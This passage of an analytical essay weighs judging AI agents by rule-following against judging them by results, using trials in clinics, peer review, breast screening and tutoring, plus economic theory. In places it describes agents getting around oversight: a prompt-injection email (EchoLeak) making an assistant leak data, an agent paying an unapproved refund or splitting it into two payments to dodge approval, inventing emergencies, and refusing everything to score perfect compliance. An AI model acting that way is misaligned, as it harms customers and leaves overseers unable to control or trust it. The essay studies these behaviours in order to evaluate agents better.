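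The numbers differ so much because most of the errors caused no harm that appeared within days. The published results imply the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. But when Penda phoned patients after eight days, only 4.3% of those seen without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those seen with it. That difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

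The count of errors was also uncertain. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). The estimated benefit was larger when language models did the rating than when doctors did. Based on GPT-4.1's ratings, treatment errors fell by 22%.

OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. The report states the result for patients openly, but the phrase "errors averted" could be misunderstood because it sounds like an outcome when it describes the quality of care. Fewer errors may still be valuable. For example, untreated high blood pressure can cause harm years later, which neither study could have detected.

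### An agent that advised peer reviewers

In peer review, too, better writing is easier to measure than better decisions. ICLR, a large AI conference, tested an agent that read reviewers' comments on submitted papers and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers. It could suggest making a vague criticism more specific or rephrasing a rude remark, or point out where the paper already answered a reviewer's question. It could not edit the reviews.

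*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial covering 44,831 reviews. The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of them for feedback, and the agent posted feedback on 18,946. The agent judged that most of the other selected reviews needed none. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group, so the feedback prompted many reviewers to revise.

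The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average, but across all the reviews selected for feedback, including those whose reviewers chose not to revise, the average gain over the control group was 14 words.

Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These reviews all came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the agent's suggestions, so the 89% shows what can happen when a reviewer takes most of the advice, which few did. In their post for the conference, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, Zou and Thakkar wrote that the feedback improved quality "in 89% of the cases" without mentioning this selection.

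The raters may also have been swayed by the length of the reviews. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, using ten reviews from NeurIPS, another AI conference. They padded each review by repeating section headings, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the multiple-choice ratings in full. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding any information. They randomly gave each of 458 evaluators either the short or the long version of one review.

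Padding the reviews raised the average score from 3.73 to 4.29 out of 7. Across pairs of one evaluator of the long version and one of the short version, the long version got the higher score 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The padding had its largest effect on ratings of how well the review covered what it should, although it added no new content.

Length alone probably doesn't explain the ICLR result. Padding that nearly tripled the length of reviews produced a preference of only 64%, and the ICLR revisions typically added far fewer words. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because each of Goldberg and colleagues' evaluators saw one version, whereas the ICLR raters compared two versions of the same review. When two texts are nearly identical, even a slight preference for length could decide many comparisons.

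The examples published by Thakkar and colleagues show both real and doubtful improvements. One reviewer complained in a single sentence that a paper relied on a strong assumption, and the revision explained how two earlier papers had dealt with it. Another reviewer pasted in two questions the agent had written. A better test would have included a third version of each review, padded to the same length as the revision.

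The effects on later stages of the review process were small. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the agent had been assigned to their reviewer, and the reviewers' own answers were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, but these are again measures of length. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers for which at least one review had been selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, though the trial can't rule out an increase of about three percentage points.

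Zou and Thakkar say this is consistent with the agent's goal of improving the discussion, not arguing for or against papers. That is reasonable, and the acceptance rate would have been a poor measure of success anyway, because it could have stayed the same even if the agent had helped the conference accept better papers in place of worse ones.

Measuring whether reviewers catch serious mistakes would be more informative. Slides from the 2025 NeurIPS workshop *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* describe such a test at an AI conference. Nihar Shah, one of Goldberg's co-authors, and others inserted a major error into a paper's main claims and checked whether reviewers questioned it. The ICLR trial included no such test, so it shows that the agent changed what reviewers wrote but not whether the conference made better decisions.

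### Breast screening and missed cancers

Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening measured an outcome that matters more directly to patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them. It therefore allocated some of the radiologists' work.

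One trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused trouble. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

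There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial's main aim was to check that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. AI met that limit, since the top of the interval, 1.18, is just below 1.20. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is subtitled "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI, 82 against 93, but chance could explain a difference of that size, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces missed cancers.

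Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and this increase was statistically significant. It looks like stronger evidence of benefit than it is. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, this is

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers, and that part would have appeared even if all the extra cancers were harmless.

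AI support led to about 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Radiologists might have found them then, or they might have appeared years later or never. The expert panel believes that finding them was a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but confirming it would take results from later screenings and, eventually, data on deaths, for which interval cancers are only a surrogate.

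The clearest improvement was for the health service. Radiologists who specialise in breast imaging are scarce, and the trial showed that they could do 44% less reading without a large increase in missed cancers. Interval cancers served as a guardrail metric, and the reduced reading freed time that radiologists could spend on other patients.

### A tutor that raised exam results

The clearest improvement in a main outcome comes from a programming course in Taipei. In 2025, Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-month trial in ten high schools (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*). All the students had the same teaching material and the same AI chatbot for help with practice problems. For a randomly chosen half, an algorithm picked each problem to suit the student, based on their coding attempts and their conversations with the chatbot. The other half worked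 through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The trial therefore tested the choice of problems, not whether an AI chatbot is better than none.

At the end, the students took a written exam in person, without AI, and external graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of that size would move the median student to about the 56th percentile.

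The exam excluded AI, which matters because a student can finish a practice problem with a chatbot's help and learn little from it. AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes earlier research in which an AI tutor had negative effects, most of which disappeared when it gave step-by-step hints instead of answers. Practice scores alone might not reveal that kind of harm.

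Chung and colleagues also measured how students behaved during the course, and their analysis suggests that personalised problems worked by keeping students more engaged. This explanation is less certain than the exam result because the researchers randomised the choice of problems but not engagement. Something else may have raised both engagement and scores.

They say the gain is, by some estimates, equivalent to six to nine months of schooling, which would be a lot for a five-month after-school course. Chung acknowledged that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate", WSB-TV reports. The students had volunteered, and many were highly motivated or had programmed before, according to The Hechinger Report, so the method may not work as well for students who are struggling. The analysis left out 277 of the 1,047 students who took part, including those who dropped out. Dropout was similar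 in both groups, which makes serious bias less likely. Nobody tested the students again months later, so the trial doesn't show how long the gain lasted.

Several differences may explain why the Taipei trial found a clear benefit and the Kenyan trial did not. In Taipei, the algorithm set the next problem and students had to solve it before continuing, whereas clinical officers in Kenya could dismiss an alert. The exam covered what the students had been practising, while a patient's recovery depends on much more than one consultation. The outcome was also easier to measure in Taipei, where every student had an exam score that could rise or fall a little. In Kenya, only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so most of the 9,347 patients provided little information about whether the tool helped.

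### Where each chain held or broke

| Study | Behaviour or output | Outcome | Links in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan clinics, Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% of patients not feeling better, against 4.3%; not significant, with most answers missing | Officers acted on more alerts once managers pressed them; benefit to patients unproven |
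| Kenyan clinics, Agweyu and colleagues | 91.8% of red alerts appropriate; officers fully followed 19.5%; better notes | Treatment failure 2.2% against 2.0%; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Weak from advice to action; unproven from better notes to recovery |
| ICLR peer review | 26.6% of reviews revised, against 9.4% | Acceptance 32.3% against 30.8%; not significant | Held from advice to revision; nobody measured whether decisions improved |
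| Swedish breast screening | 29% more cancers found with 44% less reading | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 against 1.76; ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | Held for saving work without many more missed cancers; unproven for reducing them |
| Taipei tutoring | Personalised problems; apparently more engagement | Exam scores 0.15 standard deviations higher | Held from practice to unaided performance |

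## Which measure should govern when the two disagree?

An agent may follow its instructions while its surroundings get worse, or break them while its surroundings improve. The people who run it then have to decide whether to keep it, retrain it or rewrite the instructions, and the compliance and outcome scores support different decisions. Employers have long had the same problem with people, and researchers in management and economics worked out much of the theory from the late 1970s onwards.

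### When to watch conduct and when to watch results

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi argued that the choice depends on whether a manager can measure the results of the work and whether the manager knows which steps produce them. The table gives his examples.

| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
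|---|---|---|
| **Manager knows which steps work** | Monitor either (the Apollo moon programme) | Monitor behaviour (a tin-can factory) |
| **Manager doesn't know** | Monitor results (a women's boutique) | Rely on shared values (a research laboratory) |

A boutique owner can't write down how to sell a dress but can count the sales. A laboratory director can't write down how to do basic research or count its results, so Ouchi thought laboratories had to choose people who already shared their aims. He called this clan control.

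Different parts of one brief can fall into different cells. The shop knows why it wants a supervisor to approve large refunds, so it can monitor whether the agent asks for approval. It doesn't know exactly what keeps customers coming back, so it has to judge that part of the brief by results.

Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Control: Organizational and Economic Approaches* (1985) also considers cost and risk. An employer can buy more information about behaviour, for example by hiring supervisors, or can pay for results and let the worker bear some of the risk of bad luck. The shops she studied were more likely to pay sales staff a salary, rather than commission, when managers could specify the job in advance.

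The economist Bengt Holmström showed that an employer shouldn't normally rely on results alone, even when they are easy to measure. *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) proves that any extra signal about a worker's conduct can improve the contract unless the result already contains everything the signal could reveal. In symbols, the signal is worthless only if

P(signal | result, conduct) = P(signal | result).

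This requirement has the same form as Prentice's condition for a valid surrogate endpoint and is just as hard to meet. Suppose half of all agents are careful. Careful agents check the customer's identity in 95% of conversations, and the customer stays with the shop after 70% of them. For careless agents, the figures are 50% and 60%. If the two signals are otherwise unrelated, the chance that an agent is careful, given what happened in one conversation, is as follows.

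| | Customer stayed | Customer left |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent checked identity** | 69% | 59% |
| **Agent skipped the check** | 10% | 7% |

The trace affects the estimate far more than the customer's decision, because many things besides the agent influence whether a customer stays. The customer's decision still adds some information, so it is worth keeping. Holmström's theorem also applies to signals about luck, which is a reason to compare a clinic with a nearby clinic that has no agent.

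### Paying for the wrong thing

Holmström's proof concerns a worker who chooses one thing, usually how hard to work. Most workers also choose what to work on, and Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this choice in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, teachers have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. The more the school pays for scores, the more pay teachers forgo by spending time on anything else. A flat salary can therefore be best, even when the school can accurately measure part of what it wants.

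They also showed that an employer can restrict what a worker may do instead of rewarding the work it wants done. A firm that can't measure how well an employee looks after its reputation might forbid outside work. Such rules substitute for measuring results, which is one reason to expect long lists of prohibitions in the instructions given to agents whose real value is hard to observe.

George Baker, an economist at Harvard, put a number on the distortion in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). Suppose a support agent divides its effort between answering easy questions and solving difficult problems. Each unit of effort on easy questions is worth 3 to the shop, and each unit on difficult problems is worth 4. The shop measures closed tickets, which rise by 5 for each unit of effort on easy questions and not at all for difficult problems. The true weights are (3, 4)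 and the measured weights are (5, 0). Baker's measure of how well they agree is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (√(3² + 4²) × √(5² + 0²)) = 15/25 = 0.6.

If the cost of effort rises with its square, these two ways of working cost the same.

| Effort (easy, difficult) | Cost | Closed-ticket score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), best for the measure | 25 | 25 | 15 |
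| (3, 4), best for the shop | 25 | 15 | 25 |

Effort aimed at the measure yields 60% of the value the same effort could give. If the shop switched to the better division, its score would fall from 25 to 15. A cosine of 1 would mean no distortion, and a negative cosine would mean that pursuing a higher score does harm. Baker also lets the employer choose how strongly to reward the measure, but even with the best choice, the gain after subtracting the cost of effort is 0.6², or 36%, of what an undistorted measure would allow.

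Adding a rough measure of the neglected task can help a great deal. If the shop also counted difficult problems and weighted both tasks at 5, the cosine would rise to 0.99, although the weights would still be wrong. Making the existing measure more precise doesn't help, because the angle stays the same.

### Where the comparison with an employee fails

These models describe someone who dislikes effort, wants money and would rather avoid risk. An AI agent isn't paid. Its developer trains it on a score or picks the highest-scoring version, and either can distort its work without giving it a motive. Baker's geometry still applies because it depends only on where the effort goes. The argument about risk mostly doesn't apply, because staff want extra pay if their wages depend on luck and an agent doesn't. This removes one objection to judging agents by results.

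An AI agent's conduct is also easier to monitor than a person's. An evaluator has the agent's trace and can repeat a request 100 times without the agent remembering earlier attempts, which a manager can't do with a person.

However, employees bring a lot to a job that nobody writes down. A shop that tells a clerk to keep customers happy usually doesn't need to add that the clerk must not invent discount codes, because the clerk has a reputation to lose and may be liable for fraud. An agent has only its training and its brief to rely on, and if it misjudges a case, every copy may make the same mistake. Ouchi's fourth cell, where a manager can specify neither the steps nor the results, is therefore the most difficult for agents. Training a model to hold certain values is the nearest thing to clan control, but an evaluator has only tests to judge the model by, without the years of acquaintance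 that a laboratory has with its staff.

### The case for putting conduct first

Microsoft gives priority to conduct in the draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" it released for its own models in September 2026. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the 37-page draft should guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

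The best argument for this order is that a rule often protects against something the agent can't see. The shop's agent may not know that fraudsters have been claiming refunds of just under $200, while the supervisor does. An agent that breaks the rule whenever it expects a better result is trusting its own forecast in the cases that worried the people who wrote the rule. A supervisor can also see conduct immediately and stop a bad run before it does damage, whereas results may appear only after the damage has spread.

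Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a related reason in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety and security research. Checking only where an agent ends up is not enough, because its intermediate steps can also change the world. They cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a specially written email to make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The user might still have received a good summary of the day's messages and reported a good result.

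Some researchers want to train models this way as well as judge them, by rewarding each step of the work (process supervision) instead of only the end result (outcome supervision). Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that a system trained only on results learns whatever raises the score, and that training on results is impossible when they take decades to appear.

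The best-known comparison comes from mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to predict whether a solution's final answer was right and another to score every step, using about 800,000 human labels of individual steps. Each model then selected one solution from many attempts at each of the same 500 problems. The model that scored steps selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model that scored final answers.

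An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used simpler problems and found that the two kinds of supervision gave similar rates of wrong answers. But training on final answers alone led to more solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, unless the researchers added a model that judged the steps.

These results support process supervision in fields where a person can say whether each step is valid. They support it less in a shop or clinic, where nobody may know which steps work. A model can also learn to exploit the judge of its steps. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, reported in its paper on the model DeepSeek-R1 (2025) that this was partly why it gave up on rewarding individual steps. It got strong results in mathematics and programming by rewarding mainly correct final answers. Checking that each step is valid also doesn't show that an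 agent followed its instructions, since it can reason validly towards breaking a rule.

### The case for putting results first

Medicine has the strongest tradition of judging by results. In 2001, an American working group on biomarkers defined a clinical endpoint as something that reflects how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". The tradition comes from experiences such as the trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats, in which researchers learned only by counting deaths that a reasonable theory was wrong.

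The same argument applies to any set of instructions. A rule contains a guess about what will help, and checking whether the agent obeyed can't test that guess. In the Kenyan trial, the work looked better, but the benefit to patients remained unproven. A person who cares about patients will also find it odd to rate a clinic highly because its agent followed a procedure that helps nobody.

*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* describes a business version of this idea, in which an agent is judged by whether it achieved the goal its stakeholders set, regardless of how. The paper associates this approach with IBM and the evaluation company Galileo AI. One of its metrics divides business value by the cost of running the agent. In the paper's example, a healthcare agent that saves $15,000 in processing costs and uses $300 of computing scores 50.

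That agent would score the same 50 if it had saved the money by skipping checks that protect patients. The people who set the goal also decide what counts as achieving it, so the score doesn't include harm to anyone else. Even this paper doesn't rely on results alone. Its Tool Dexterity Index takes off a point when an agent misuses a tool, and its Autonomy Index counts how often a person had to step in.

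Medicine demands good outcomes, but it also sets firm limits on how researchers may pursue them. A researcher who cured patients by enrolling them in a trial without their consent would still have done wrong, and an ethics committee would have stopped the trial before anyone saw the results.

### Compliance as a limit, results as the aim

The third position turns that arrangement into a general rule. The evaluator first excludes any agent that breaks important rules too often, and then chooses the one that does the most good:

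maximise E[benefit] subject to P(serious breach) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable rate. Suppose agent A scores 70 for benefit and seriously breaks its brief in 0.1% of cases, and agent B scores 90 and breaks it in 4%. With a limit of 1%, the evaluator chooses A however much good B does. Under a weighted sum, B would win unless each percentage point of breaches cost more than about five points of benefit, and a still more beneficial agent could always buy its way past the penalty.

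OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, is close to this position. Its October 2026 version sets out five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. Minimising harm means keeping to firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.

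Within the limits, OpenAI wants models to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that deals most directly with the conflict. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore allows the model to point out what the person has overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of their eventual choice as a choice they have made.

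Microsoft and OpenAI differ less than this classification suggests. Both put some rules above finishing the task, and Microsoft presumably also wants its models to be useful. But Microsoft starts with human control and accepts that some tasks will fail as a result, while OpenAI starts with what people are trying to achieve and then adds limits. Anthropic's constitution for Claude differs more from both. Mowshowitz describes it as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the contrast has widened.

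Neither company has shown that its models behave as described. Microsoft's text is a draft for future models, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in a hard case.

### An agent that breaks its brief and helps

Suppose the agent pays a $180 refund without approval while the shop's supervisor is away. The customer's claim was honest, and she is delighted. The agent did well if results govern, but it failed if conduct governs.

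A single happy customer is very weak evidence, because the agent may have been lucky. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people judge a decision to operate more favourably if the patient survives, even when they know the odds were the same. An evaluator who reads the result before the trace can make the same error.

It is useful to ask what would happen if the agent broke the rule every time. If faster payment earns the shop $5 in goodwill for each honest claim, and five of every 100 large claims are false ones that the supervisor would have caught, then per 100 large claims the shop gains 95 × $5 = $475 and loses 5 × $180 = $900. It ends up $425 worse off, although 95% of the breaches looked like good service.

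If only one claim in 100 were false, the shop would gain $495, lose $180 and come out $315 ahead. The rule would then cost more than it saved, and the shop should change it. But the agent couldn't have known this from one conversation, and the shop can learn it without letting the agent break the rule by checking how many claims its supervisors reject. Good results from breaches are therefore a reason to revise the brief, but rarely to excuse the agent.

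An evaluator can see from a single trace that nobody approved the refund, but needs many conversations to distinguish good conduct from luck by their results. With the 70% and 60% retention rates used earlier, the evaluator would need about 350 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

This reasoning is least convincing when stopping is dangerous. A customer can wait until Monday for a refund, but an agent that dispatches ambulances may have a rule to confirm the address when the caller has lost consciousness after giving it once. Failing the task to obey the rule would not be safe there. Microsoft's order of priorities therefore suits settings where doing nothing does little harm. Elsewhere, the people who write the agent's instructions have to say in advance what it should do when it can't comply. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI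 wants its models to ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative, which helps if someone is there to answer.

### An agent that keeps its brief and harms

The pricing agents in Keppo and colleagues' study are a harder test, because they followed their instructions and customers paid more. An evaluator who puts conduct first would have no reason to fail them, but one who puts results first would fail them, at least if customers count as part of the agents' surroundings.

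The third position doesn't settle the matter by itself. Keeping prices high without an agreement between sellers is generally lawful, so a rule against breaking the law may not apply. High prices are a foreseeable result, but the sellers also wanted them, so faithfulness to the sellers' intent gives the agent no reason to stop. The limits protect customers only if someone has explicitly included customers' interests in them.

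OpenAI's rules on side effects show why it matters who may waive a limit. Mowshowitz points out that the October revision moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to the user's level, so a user can explicitly override it. He regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference. Users are well placed to accept side effects on their own files but not on behalf of strangers, whom the firm boundaries have to protect.

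In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) already listed harm that a model could cause simply by following instructions, and told its models to obey unless a request fell into specific categories that called for a refusal or a safer reply. That rule works for a request for help with violence, but it can't work for the 10,000 agents that overload a clinic's booking page, because no single request falls into one of those categories. Only someone with authority over many briefs can end that kind of harm.

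Putting conduct first is reasonable only if somebody is watching the results and can pause the agent even when it is following its instructions. How quickly they act also matters. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and following its instructions harms 2% of customers. If the company reviews results every 30 days, 600 customers are harmed before anyone looks, compared with 140 if it reviews them weekly.

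An agent can also follow every rule without doing anything useful. If every rule in a brief is a prohibition, an agent that refuses all requests gets a perfect compliance score. The sociologist Robert Merton described the human version in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), where officials come to treat the rules as the purpose of their work. Trade unions that "work to rule" deliberately slow a service by following every regulation exactly. Compliance therefore works better as a requirement to meet than as a score to maximise, because agents that meet it are then compared on benefit, where the one that refuses everything comes last.

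A related failure is obeying instructions too literally, as the agent does when it splits a $180 refund into two payments of $90. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* tells models to prioritize both the letter and the spirit of higher-ranking instructions when instructions conflict, and the October version adds that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly. An unexpected drop in measured outcomes is often the first sign of a trick that the checks were not designed to catch.

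The two measures should govern different decisions. While it works, the agent should do only what its instructions allow, though it may always refuse or ask for help. Whether to keep those instructions should depend on results across many cases.

### Who answers for a bad brief?

If an agent does harm while following its instructions, responsibility moves to the people who contributed. They may include the person who wrote the instructions, the person who chose to deploy the agent under them, and the developer who decided which harmful instructions the model would follow.

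In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The case concerned false information, not harmful instructions, but it would be strange to hold a company responsible for its agent's mistakes and not for the instructions it gave the agent.

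An evaluator can help locate the fault by changing one thing at a time. If a different agent does the same harm under the same brief, the brief is the likely cause. If the harm disappears, the first agent probably contributed to it, perhaps by misreading an ambiguous rule. The surrounding software may also be at fault. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* cites evidence that redesigning the interface an agent works through can substantially improve its results with the same model, so a model's reported score partly measures the tools around it. For example, a company can't fairly blame the model for failing to ask a supervisor if it gave the agent no way to reach one.

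Responsibility should also depend on what people could have known. The people who write a brief can't foresee every effect, and the first clinic harmed by competing booking agents may have no one to blame. Once someone has measured the harm, people can no longer claim they couldn't have known about it. This gives companies an incentive to avoid measuring outcomes, so regulators or customers have good reason to insist on it.

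### Which disagreements would more evidence settle?

Some of the dispute is about facts. Evaluators can find out how often breaches of a given rule turn out well, how well compliance predicts results, and how good an agent's judgement is in cases its brief didn't cover. They can also measure the drawbacks of extra safeguards. Qi and colleagues note that safeguards may reduce catastrophic failures while making a system less useful, and the size of that trade-off differs between a code repository and a hospital.

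Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had seen the same perfect trial. People can agree that an agent raises average benefit by 10% and harms one outsider in 1,000, and still disagree about whether to use it. They can also disagree about whether an agent should choose for its user, even if they agree it would choose better. Mowshowitz summarizes OpenAI's view as warning people about a foolish choice, then letting them make it. Someone who cares only about welfare will see avoidable losses in that policy, while someone who values people's right to run their own lives will accept those losses.

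A company might rank human control above results for either of two reasons, which are easy to confuse because they support the same rule. It might doubt its agents' judgement, in which case it should gradually loosen the rule as it gets good evidence that their judgement is sound. Or it might believe that people ought to decide even when an agent would decide better, in which case no improvement in the agents is a reason to change the rule. Companies that publish such rules should say which reason they have, since outsiders can't otherwise tell what evidence would count against the rules.

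## What would an evaluation that measures both look like?

The example and figures in this section are invented. A city rents out homes in 150 districts. Each district has one repair crew and its own queue of jobs, and the city can't afford more crews. When tenants notice a fault, the crew fixes it within 14 days about half the time. A company offers the city an agent that tenants can message when something breaks. The agent asks questions, collects a photo and files a repair request with the housing office.

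Tenants who use the agent may well get faster repairs, but with a fixed number of crews, they may do so only by moving ahead of their neighbours in the queue. The city wants to know whether more homes across a whole district would get repaired on time.

This could plausibly happen if better requests led to fewer wasted visits. One visit in five is wasted because the crew arrives without the right part or finds nobody at home. Halving that share would make 90 of every 100 visits useful instead of 80, which might raise the share of repairs done on time from 50% to about 56%.

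Evaluators call this kind of step-by-step account a theory of change. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) advises departments to write one before launch and to include possible harms. It also suggests a "pre-mortem", in which people assume the project has failed and propose reasons. A housing officer taking part would probably suggest the queue as one reason.

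### From the brief to behaviour metrics

The city gives the agent four instructions:

- File a complete request for every fault a tenant reports, with the room, a photo and the times when someone will be home.
- Never file a fault that already has an open request.
- Grade urgency by the city's published list, using only what the tenant has said or shown.
- Help tenants get their homes repaired as soon as possible.

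The first three become behaviour metrics, and the fourth is the purpose that the outcome metric has to test.

A program can check whether each request is complete. It should then divide the number of complete requests by the number of faults that tenants mentioned, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by filing requests only for the easy faults. Duplicates are harder to find, since the agent might report one leaking pipe as "leak under sink" and later as "damp kitchen floor". The program can pick out multiple requests from the same home for a person to compare.

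Deciding whether a request was urgent takes judgement. The fair standard is what the tenant told the agent, not what the crew found on arrival, because the tenant may have exaggerated. An LLM judge can sort the requests first, and the evaluators then check its results against human labels.

They should also run the tests on an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original tau-bench, because those tasks required it to leave the database unchanged. Likewise, an agent that files no requests would never file a duplicate or exaggerate, so it would fail only the completeness metric. The city therefore requires at least 90% of reported faults to lead to a request that passes all three checks.

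### Breaches too rare to see

The city worries most about the agent breaking its instructions by inventing an emergency, such as a gas leak the tenant never mentioned, because that would pull a crew off another job. Before launch, the evaluators run 3,000 simulated conversations, many with a tenant who begs the agent to exaggerate, and find no invented emergencies.

If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none in 3,000 independent runs would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the rate in conversations like these is below about 0.1%. Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three, when they study side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval as 3/*n* when none of *n* patients has had a particular side effect.

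The limit is the highest rate the evaluators can't rule out, so it shouldn't be mistaken for an estimate of the actual rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects look more common than they are. But 0.1% may still be too high to accept. If the agent files 60,000 requests a year, it could invent up to 60 emergencies, and the evaluators would need 30,000 clean runs to lower that limit to six.

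The upper limit also depends on what share of invented emergencies the evaluators' check catches. If it would catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the 3,000 runs are 30 repeats of each of 100 conversations, they provide much less information than 3,000 different conversations would.

### The outcome and the guardrails

The main outcome is the share of households with a fault that get it fixed within 14 days of noticing it, whether or not they use the agent.

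The office's records are an unreliable measure of this because the agent changes which requests tenants file. Suppose tenants in one district file 100 requests and the crew completes 50 on time. With the agent, filing is so easy that tenants add 25 small jobs, such as dripping taps, and the crew completes 20 of those on time. The on-time rate rises from 50% to 56% (70 of 125), even if none of the original 100 repairs came any sooner.

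The evaluators therefore phone households at random in each district until they have found 100 with a fault from a fixed list, such as a broken lock or no hot water. They ask when the tenant noticed the fault and when it was fixed. The survey includes people who never filed a request, and the office can't improve its figures by closing jobs early. Tenants may misremember dates, so the evaluators check some answers against the crews' job sheets.

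The city sets two guardrail metrics. In districts where only some tenants have the agent, tenants without it must not wait on average more than two days longer than tenants in districts where no one has it. Staff hours at the housing office must not rise by more than 5%.

A lottery then puts the districts into three groups of 50. In the first group no tenants get the agent, in the second a random half do, and in the third all do. The main comparison is between the first and third groups, and the second shows whether users gain at their neighbours' expense. For simplicity, suppose all tenants who are offered the agent use it.

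Because each crew stays in its own district, users can't overtake tenants in the districts without agents.

### How many districts does it take?

The city decides that a gain of five points, from 50% to 55%, is the smallest that would justify the price. If every household's result were independent of the others, the number needed in each group would be

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.50 × 0.50) + (0.55 × 0.45)] / 0.05² ≈ 1,560.

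The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real.

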